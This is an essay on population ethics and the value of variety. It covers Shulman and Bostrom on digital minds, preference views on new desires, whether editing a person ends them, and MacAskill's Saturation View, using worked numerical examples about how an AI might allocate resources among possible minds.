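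The argument doesn't depend entirely on hedonism. A designer could give a mind desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist. Digital minds might also have more of the goods on an objective list, because they could pursue long projects without losing motivation and keep up more friendships for longer. Shulman and Bostrom suggest reducing friendship to parts such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and then reassembling them as efficiently as possible. Someone who values friendship may doubt that the result would still be friendship, so the argument is weaker for friendship than for pleasure.

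A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* confuses the claim that a single digital mind might gain more from a resource than any human could with the claim that many digital minds might gain more together. Fast copying supports only the second claim. The difference doesn't matter on the total view, but it does matter to someone who thinks that small benefits to many people can't outweigh a person's life.

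The most efficient minds could be small or large, depending on how welfare grows with size. Suppose the AI can spend its 1,000 units on a thousand minds of size 1, each with a welfare of 1, or on a single mind of size 1,000. The small minds have a total welfare of 1,000. If welfare grows with the square root of size, the large mind has a welfare of about 32. If welfare grows with size to the power of 1.5, the large mind has a welfare of about 31,600. The first case resembles Parfit's world Z, and the second resembles Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary being that gains more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if minds of human size turned out to be the most efficient.

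The person-affecting defence of humans fails once such beings exist, because they too are then existing people with claims of their own. The philosopher Nicholas Agar sees this as a reason not to create them. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand over everything and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and instead propose something like giving 99.99 per cent of resources to the new minds and 0.01 per cent to humans.

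With enough resources, that compromise loses almost nothing on the total view. Suppose the AI has 10 million units of resources. Using them all for lives without boredom would produce a total of 80 million. If it sets aside 0.01 per cent, or 1,000 units, for a hundred people with varied lives, the total falls by 7,100, less than 0.01 per cent. But strict maximisers would still want those 1,000 units, and the new minds could outvote or overpower the humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating minds that are motivated to uphold the agreement, though they recognise that this method may be objectionable even if the outcome is acceptable. The AI would again be solving a conflict by choosing what people will want.

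### Whether new satisfied desires count

A preference-based AI faces a choice like Narveson's, but about desires instead of people. Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that one could favour satisfying the desires people already have but be neutral about creating and satisfying new ones. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls this the *reactive* view. On the opposing *proactive* view, every new satisfied desire is a gain.

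Christoph Fehige gives an example against the proactive view. Someone paints a tree beside the Sydney Opera House red, and Kate then takes a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. She now has one more satisfied desire, but she hardly seems better off. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige argues that a satisfied preference is only as good as having no preference at all, because satisfying it does no more than avoid the harm of frustration. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*.

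The difference is large when an AI designs whole populations. Suppose each varied person has ten desires, nine satisfied and one frustrated, while each person without boredom has one desire, which is satisfied. A frustrated desire counts for −1 on both views.

| | Satisfied desires count for +1 | Satisfied desires count for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 varied people | 800 | −100 |
| 1,000 people without boredom | 1,000 | 0 |
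| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

On Fehige's view, the AI has no reason to fill the universe with minds that only want a red button pressed. But the view also implies that an empty world is better than one containing the varied people, because some of their desires go unmet. This is a serious problem, since nearly every life worth having includes some disappointment. The AI would even have a reason to delete any desire of Ruth's that it can't satisfy, unless it has to count the wishes she had before the edit.

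Dietz raises a further problem for reactive views in general. Death seems bad for a newborn baby or a heartbroken lover who has no strong desires about the distant future. The proactive view can explain this by the loss of all the satisfied desires they would have gone on to form, an explanation the reactive view lacks. Dietz also thinks that satisfying a new desire benefits the person who has it, however they came by it. If a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, giving her the book does her some good even if the hypnosis didn't. So an AI that wrongly created a million minds with odd desires couldn't then ignore what they wanted.

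### When an edit replaces someone

A deep enough edit to a mind might end one person and create another. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy personal identity, and Williams doubted whether someone has reason to want a future in which their character is wholly different. Ruth would surely survive having her boredom made painless, but it is less clear that she would survive losing her boredom, her ambitions and her interest in her friends all at once.

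Suppose Ruth has another hundred years to live with a welfare of 6 a year, and a deep edit to her mind would raise the figure to 8. If she survives the edit, she gains 200 units. If the edit instead replaces her with a new person, she loses 600 and the new person gains 800. On the total view, both outcomes are an improvement of 200, and so is painlessly killing Ruth and building a happier person from scratch. On a person-affecting view, the edit is a gain of 200 for Ruth if she survives it and a loss of 600 to her if she doesn't.

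Defenders of the total view can point out that killing people causes fear and grief, which lower the total. This is a good reply in the present world, but an AI that could edit Ruth could also edit her friends so that they didn't grieve, and nobody would fear the replacements if nobody knew about them. A theory could instead treat each death as bad in itself. If a death counted for −300, replacing Ruth would no longer be worthwhile, but replacing her with someone whose welfare was 10 a year still would be. A rule against killing would give firmer protection, and defenders of the total view can add one without changing how the view ranks outcomes.

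Whether the edit replaces people also matters to those who give existing people extra weight. Someone might count the welfare of existing people ten times as much as that of newcomers. If the hundred people with varied lives would survive the edit, this person should favour editing them and creating 900 others, which gives a weighted total of 15,200, compared with 9,000 for leaving them alone. If the edit would replace them, the total falls to 8,000, so this person should favour leaving them alone.

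Survival may also come in degrees. An AI could divide a deep edit into a thousand small ones spread over several decades, with no single moment at which Ruth disappears. She might then have only part of her usual stake in the life that follows. If her stake is a fraction r, the edited life is worth 800r to her, compared with 600 for her unedited life, so the edit is good for her only if r is above 0.75.

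Ruth could still agree to an edit that would end her. Agreeing would be like deciding to die and leave her home to someone happier. She might have good reasons for that, and an AI might be right to respect them, but the AI would mislead her if it described the edit as a cure for her boredom.

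## Population theories that give value to variety

Someone who prefers a hundred varied lives to a thousand contented copies needs a theory in which similarity between lives makes a population worse. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed one, the *Saturation View*, in a draft that Forethought published in April 2026. He developed it with Christian Tarsney and expects the finished version to differ.

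MacAskill compares two futures. In Variety, a vast number of people with widely different personalities, interests and accomplishments lead very good lives, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, although everyone in Homogeneity is at least as well off as anyone in Variety.

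### Why most theories prefer the copies

Nearly all population theories satisfy two principles. According to *Pareto*, if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second and someone is better off, the first is better. According to *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Together these principles rank the copies above the varied lives.

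Suppose a small varied world contains a cellist with a welfare of 9, a gardener with 8.9 and a mathematician with 8.8.

1. Raise the gardener and the mathematician to 9 and change nothing else about them. By Pareto, the new world is better than the original.
2. Now consider a world of three identical cellists, each with a welfare of 9. Like the improved world, it has three people at 9, so by Anonymity the two are equally good.
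3. The three cellists are therefore better than the original three people.

The argument doesn't rely on totals or averages, so it applies to the total view, the average view and critical-level views. It also applies to egalitarian views, because the copies are perfectly equal.

To rank Variety higher, a theory has to restrict at least one of the principles. MacAskill restricts both, applying them only when the two worlds contain the same types of life. The restricted principles still permit the first step, since the gardener remains a gardener, but not the second, which replaces a gardener and a mathematician with two more cellists.

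### The case for variety

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything humanity has known. A future civilisation never creates it, because the same resources can produce a slightly better moment, which the civilisation repeats endlessly. He feels that this would be a tremendous loss. A commenter on the Forethought post on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the same thought experiment to two kinds of torture and wanted only less suffering, not variety. The commenter suspects we like variety because we have so often enjoyed it.

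MacAskill also points to things that seem to have special value the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* matters more than its thousandth replica, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement for the first expedition than for later ones. Perhaps the same is true of experiences. But the first expedition's task was also harder and less certain, so the South Pole example doesn't isolate the value of being first.

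He also argues that valuing variety helps with other problems in population ethics, including the Repugnant Conclusion. This is a reason to take the whole theory seriously, but it gives little independent support to the claim that variety is good.

### One perfect moment, repeated without boredom

The argument most relevant to boredom concerns a single life. Suppose you could live for an extremely long time, either reliving your best possible experience or having a wide range of wonderful ones. MacAskill thinks most people would choose variety, even if the repeated experience never bored them.

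This is close to the choice between Plan World and Plan Mind, with Plan Mind at its most attractive. If MacAskill is right, endless repetition is bad even without boredom. An AI that removed Ruth's boredom would end her complaints about hearing one song forever, but her life would still lack the things a varied life contains.

However, his argument doesn't show that Ruth should keep her boredom, because an AI can also provide variety to people who never get bored. Like Yudkowsky's case for novelty, it is a reason not to edit people so that they have only one pleasure, but it gives hardly any reason not to make their boredom painless.

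MacAskill offers no survey of what people would choose. Paolo Lammens, another commenter on the Forethought post, doubts that anyone can imagine never getting bored, because nothing in human experience resembles it. People might agree to assume they would never get bored and still picture themselves sick of the experience. This is a serious worry, since many participants in the experience machine surveys resisted the conditions they were given. The question would be hard to settle without asking people who had lived for a long time without boredom.

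A reader of MacAskill's replies on LessWrong adds that he would pick the most amazing experience every time if he couldn't remember the earlier repetitions. But the reader is choosing what to experience next, whereas MacAskill is asking which whole life is better. Someone could sensibly want to hear the best song at each moment and still regret a life spent hearing only that song.

Even if variety matters within a life, it might not matter across lives, because no one person experiences the repetition. MacAskill connects the two cases with an idea from the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, who suggested judging a world by imagining that you will live every life in it. A billion identical lives would then be a billion repetitions for you. He concedes that the trade-offs across lives may differ from those within one, but thinks the comparison should carry some weight. It carries little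 for anyone who thinks the boundaries between people are morally important, because no actual person lives all those lives.

### Value that levels off

The Saturation View expresses the preference for variety mathematically. Forethought's summary compares possible experiences to colours on a wheel, with similar experiences close together. Each happy experience adds current to the lights over its own colour and nearby colours. The first few brighten that part of the wheel a lot, and later ones add less and less.

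In the theory's terms, every experience has a *type*, which covers such things as its complexity, what it is about and whether it feels like joy or awe. How much welfare it contains is not part of its type. A happy experience adds *intensity* to its own type and to similar ones, in proportion to its welfare. A *saturation function*, φ, then converts the intensity at each point into value. The function keeps rising, but ever more slowly, and never reaches its ceiling. Suffering goes through the same calculation separately, and the value of a world is

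sum of φ(positive intensity) − sum of φ(negative intensity)

where each sum covers every type. MacAskill's full version replaces the sums with integrals and allows some regions to count for more than others.

The theory could also use whole lives as its units. MacAskill leans towards using experiences, because a theory that used lives might favour helping someone with an unusual life over someone worse off whose life resembled many others.

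### A world with nine types

MacAskill's draft illustrates the theory with a grid of three rows and three columns. The centre cell holds experiences whose welfare is between −0.01 and 0.01, and the other eight hold everything better or worse than that. An experience in one of the eight outer cells spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. A corner type therefore reaches four cells and an edge type reaches six. Experiences in the centre affect only the centre. The saturation function is

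φ(x) = x / (x + 1)

so an intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and no cell can reach 1.

In the draft's example, two red experiences have a welfare of 3 and 5, a purple one has 6 and a turquoise one has −4. Their overall value is 2 if red is in a corner, purple is on the edge beside it and turquoise is in another corner. Red's total welfare of 8 gives each of four cells an intensity of 2. Purple gives each of six cells an intensity of 1, and those six include all four of red's.

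| Cells | Intensity in each | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reached by red and purple | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Two reached only by purple | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four reached by turquoise suffering | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| **Whole world** | | | **2** |

Some cells receive both happiness and suffering. The model applies φ to each separately and then subtracts, so the centre cell contributes 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

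A monoculture can reach at most six cells, each worth less than 1, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains, whereas a varied world can reach all nine cells and its value can get arbitrarily close to 9. The next table compares worlds with the same total welfare, either all in one edge type or divided equally among the eight outer types.

| Total welfare | One type | Eight types |
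|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 54 | 5.40 | 7.59 |
| 5,400 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

When there is little welfare, variety hardly matters and the values are close to total welfare. With 5,400 units of welfare, doubling the monoculture's population would add less than 0.01 to its value.

The total view ranks a thousand lives without boredom (a total welfare of 8,000) above a hundred varied ones (900). Giving value to variety can reverse this ranking. If the lives without boredom all belong to one edge type and the varied lives are spread evenly over the eight outer types, the lives without boredom have a value of just under 6 in the model, and the varied lives about 8.9.

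### When repetition starts to matter

The nine-cell model exaggerates how quickly copies lose value, and MacAskill doesn't want his full theory to behave that way. He prefers what he calls *soft saturation*, in which value grows almost in proportion to welfare until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. It might take trillions of trillions of trillions of them to get halfway to the ceiling. Another way to get this result is to change the function. For example,

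φ(x) = x / (1 + x^10)^(1/10)

stays within about one part in ten thousand of a straight line until it is halfway up.

On this version, a thousand people without boredom would be far too few to reach saturation. The AI should create them, as the total view recommends, because 8,000 is much more than 900. It would have reason to choose variety only after making a vast number of similar minds.

Ruth's ten thousand hearings of one song would also be a negligible number of near-copies, so on this theory the last hearing would be worth almost as much as the first if she enjoyed it as much. This fits awkwardly with the argument from a single life. If repeating one experience spoils a life after a few centuries, repetition must start to matter within a person long before it matters across a galaxy. MacAskill could add a separate account of variety within a life, and he mentions a two-stage theory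 that would first combine experiences into lives and then combine lives into a world. Without such an addition, his theory gives an AI almost no reason to refuse Ruth her repeated song, even though it counts against a universe of identical songs.

### Keeping out muzak and potatoes

The Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any number of excellent ones. In the nine-cell model, barely happy experiences can light up only the centre cell, so a world with only those experiences is always worth less than 1. A varied world of excellent experiences can be worth almost 9.

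The model also blocks the Mere Addition Paradox, in which a series of apparent improvements leads to the worse world. MacAskill starts with 10^49 excellent experiences of each outer type, all with a welfare of 10. He then makes these slightly better and adds 10^100 barely happy ones, which brings the world a little closer to 9. The next step would share out the welfare so that every experience was barely happy. But the excellent types have no barely happy versions, so this would destroy most of the variety. The principle that favours equality applies only if types stay the same, so it doesn't support this step.

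The result depends on an assumption that MacAskill calls *low-welfare confinement*, which is that barely happy experiences, in any number or arrangement, can never produce as much value as better ones can. The nine-cell model satisfies this assumption by design, because it puts all the barely happy experiences in one cell.

MacAskill argues in one defence that the landscape should include only variety worth having, and that our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence about which variety that is. Lammens calls this assumption an ad hoc patch and thinks barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* similarly objects that the mathematics rests on its creators' moral intuitions, not on independent facts. Every population theory relies on intuitions to some extent, but here the intuition is very close to the conclusion,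 which makes MacAskill's solution less of a discovery than it first appears.

MacAskill's other defence is that some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight, can't be barely good, though a bike ride can. This seems right for particular experiences but is weaker for whole lives, since the ecstasy and agony in a life can nearly cancel out. Enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could light up most of the landscape. He accepts that consequence if experiences are the units, and says it doesn't seem repugnant to him.

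The assumption would be harder to defend if an AI could design minds. Such an AI could build millions of kinds of creature, each mildly pleased by something different. Whether together they would count as more than a small, low-value part of the range of possible lives depends on how finely the theory divides types, which nobody has worked out.

### Why value should have a ceiling

A reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that diminishing returns don't require an upper limit, since a logarithm rises more and more slowly without one, and that using a logarithm would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion.

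If φ in the nine-cell model is replaced with the natural logarithm of x + 1, and an excellent world has an intensity of 10^50 in every cell, each cell is worth about 115 and the world about 1,036. Barely happy experiences still reach only the centre cell, but once their intensity there exceeds about 10^450, they are worth more than the whole excellent world. A monoculture that reached six cells would need an intensity of only about 10^75 in each to be worth more than the excellent world. Both results therefore still occur with a logarithm, but only at very high intensities.

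MacAskill's draft justifies the ceiling partly on the grounds that there are only so many different kinds of life. The reader replies that such a limit would depend on the observer, and that another happy person is good however many similar people exist. Someone who agrees will find the ceiling arbitrary.

The ceiling also prevents *fanaticism*, the pursuit of tiny chances of enormous gains. On the total view, an AI should give up a guaranteed paradise for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently larger one. In the nine-cell model, no world is worth more than 9, so a gamble that otherwise yields nothing can beat a guaranteed paradise worth 8 only if the chance of winning is above 8/9. A logarithm would set no such limit. Preventing fanaticism is probably the best reason to want a ceiling, though it supports a limit on value in general, not specifically on the value of copies.

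### Variety that nobody notices

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. No one inside the world needs to care about the extra variety, or even know about it.

*The Reified Referent*, a critique of the Saturation View, describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In a second world, both have the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer either world, but the Saturation View ranks the first world higher for its variety. The critique argues that this ranking makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

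In his follow-up to readers' comments, MacAskill replies that the value of variety was always a claim about the pattern of a world, not about benefit to any individual. Strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life has less pleasure at some moments than they could have had, and we don't usually think the loss at those moments is grounds for complaint.

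The reply works for people who already accept that something can have value without anyone feeling it, but it gives a committed hedonist no reason to change their mind. *The Reified Referent* also has a difficulty, because nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. It answers that adding up welfare merely counts what people feel, whereas the Saturation View introduces an additional preference. Commenters respond that addition is also a choice of method. Thornley's version avoids this dispute because Pareto compares worlds person by person, without summing their welfare.

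Some readers simply think Homogeneity is better. MacAskill says that is fair and that his theory probably won't persuade them, though he asks them to consider the choice within a life and the total view's other problems.

### Variety as a means or a hedge

People who dislike Homogeneity may be objecting to something other than its lack of variety. A reader of Forethought's newsletter notes that if everyone were a copy of one person from Variety, the friends that person remembers would not exist. If the copies knew the truth, they might also find each other dull company. On an objective list or desire theory, either problem could lower their welfare. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up suggests that an AI should then copy whole communities instead of individuals, and finds an improved Earth repeated many times much less disturbing than a universe of clones.

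This explains part of the intuition but doesn't affect the proof, which stipulates that the copies are at least as well off with everything of this kind taken into account. Lammens thinks people forget that stipulation and count the harm of monotony twice, once in the copies' welfare and again in the value of the world.

Variety may also be useful because nobody knows for certain what is good or which minds can feel. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to allocate between two designs of mind. Exactly one design is conscious, with a 60 per cent chance that it is the first, and each unit allocated to the conscious design produces 10 units of welfare. Allocating everything to the first design produces either 1,000 units of welfare or none, with an average of 600. Dividing the resources equally produces 500 for certain.

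An AI that maximised expected welfare would still choose the monoculture, because 600 is more than 500. A risk-averse AI might choose the mixture. It might also hedge against *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which ethical theory is right. If it were unsure whether pleasure or friendship matters more, it could create some minds rich in pleasure and others rich in friendship. Uncertainty therefore gives even a hedonist developer a practical reason not to let an AI fill the universe with one design too early. But this reason would weaken as the AI became more confident, whereas the Saturation View would favour variety even if the AI knew everything.

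MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful and that hedging is sometimes right, but says Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for both. A LessWrong reader objects that this doesn't show the feeling has any other source. The best test would be a case in which variety has no use and nothing is uncertain, so it matters a lot whether people can imagine repeating a perfect moment without boredom.

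### Lives that others have already lived

On the Saturation View, how much good an AI does by making someone happy can depend on what people in another galaxy have experienced. If enough of them have already had very similar experiences, one more adds almost nothing. A reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that, on this view, giving one person the first M&M in history could be better than giving vast numbers of people lives of perfect bliss, if that kind of bliss was already common enough.

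MacAskill replies that such cases are rare. Each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape, so distant aliens make a difference only if their experiences closely resemble ours and there are enormous numbers of them. He also thinks any theory that values variety will have this dependence, because how much variety something adds depends on what else exists. Tobias Häberli, on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous numbers, so a theory designed to avoid it can't dismiss its own problems with large numbers as unusual.

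An infinite universe would make this worse. If it already contains infinitely many experiences of every type, the landscape is as bright as it can be and nothing anyone does makes a difference. MacAskill recognises that we may live in such a universe, and leans towards using an extended number system with *infinitesimals*, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Helping someone would then still make the world better, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

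### Worlds full of suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory concerns suffering. If the badness of suffering levels off in the same way as the value of happiness, more of a common kind of torture makes the world only very slightly worse. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

In the nine-cell model, suppose a world already contains 6,000 units of suffering of one edge type. Each of the six cells it reaches has an intensity of 1,000 and is within a thousandth of its limit. No further amount of that suffering can lower the world's value by more than 0.006. A single barely happy experience with a welfare of 0.009 in an empty centre cell raises the world's value by almost 0.009. Under the model, adding the happy experience therefore makes the world better overall even if a trillion more victims come with it, though the torture is as bad for each of them as it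 was for the first victim.

The alternative is to let suffering add up without limit while happiness still has a ceiling. In the nine-cell model, 9,001 experiences with a welfare of −0.001 would then outweigh the best possible collection of good ones. This is a reversed Repugnant Conclusion. It also brings back fanaticism, because an AI could accept the certainty of terrible suffering to avoid a tiny chance of something much worse.

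MacAskill would soften the problem by making the limit on badness astronomically large, so that additional suffering would count for little only in very extreme worlds. He also argues that any theory with such a limit has similar implications once an agent maximises expected value under uncertainty. That may be true, but it leaves a choice between two very bad results. A developer could avoid part of the danger by forbidding an AI to create such suffering, whatever its theory of value implied.

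### Copies that count once

The Saturation View is easy to confuse with the claim that identical experiences are literally one experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls that claim *Unification* and argues against it. He defends *Duplication*, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences.

Bostrom's main ethical argument is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no additional pain, so a hedonist would have no objection to it. If the universe is also infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could cause new pleasure or pain. He also finds it odd that a brain might become conscious one night because its state was new, and stop two minutes later because it had entered a state that already existed elsewhere.

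Unification is about how many experiences exist, whereas the Saturation View is about how much each one adds to the value of a world, so someone can accept Duplication and still hold the Saturation View. Unification combined with the total view also supports a different future from the Saturation View.

| | Unification with the total view | Saturation View |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of a happy experience | Adds nothing | Adds almost as much as the original, until there are very many |
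| A near-copy with one colour changed | Adds its full value | Adds about as much as an exact copy |
| The best future | Huge numbers of nearly identical experiences | A wide range of different experiences |

MacAskill considered basing his theory on Unification, but the future that Unification ranks best is still close to a monoculture. His own theory avoids that problem, but a version of Bostrom's argument about pain still applies to it. Even if a copy of an agonizing experience is a separate experience, the theory can give it almost no weight once enough similar experiences exist.

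### A hundred films and a hundred strangers

Wei Dai compared boredom with scope insensitivity in a 2009 LessWrong post, "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity", which *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity* quotes. He asks how much you would pay to see a typical film once and to see it a hundred times, and how much you would pay to save one stranger's life and to save a hundred. Most people wouldn't pay close to a hundred times as much in either case. We call this boredom when it applies to films, but psychologists call it *scope insensitivity* when it applies to lives, meaning that concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of people affected.

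Yudkowsky treats boredom as something to cherish and scope insensitivity as a mistake. Dai says that any argument for valuing every life equally shouldn't apply just as well to every viewing of a film, though he doesn't claim that we must either keep both boredom and scope insensitivity or reject both.

The Saturation View suggests that saving a hundred strangers differs from watching the same film a hundred times because the strangers are different people. As a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, a closer comparison would be saving a hundred copies of one stranger. With soft saturation, even those copies would together count for almost a hundred times as much as one. The theory therefore doesn't justify scope insensitivity in any choice people face today.

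Dai and MacAskill disagree more directly about repetition. Dai thinks we don't value watching a film apart from the good feelings it gives us. If so, an AI that kept those feelings from fading would remove our reason to watch anything else. MacAskill's example of the perfect moment implies that we would still have a reason to watch something else.

Dai is nevertheless cautious about such edits. He sympathises with a music lover who misses being moved by a favourite piece, and with a wife who wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband. But people who removed some kinds of boredom and left others might end up doing the one thing they never tired of, over and over. People who removed their scope insensitivity might sacrifice everything else they valued to help strangers. He expects that after careful thought people would reduce some kinds of boredom without eliminating them, and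 become more empathetic without caring about each additional life as much as the first.
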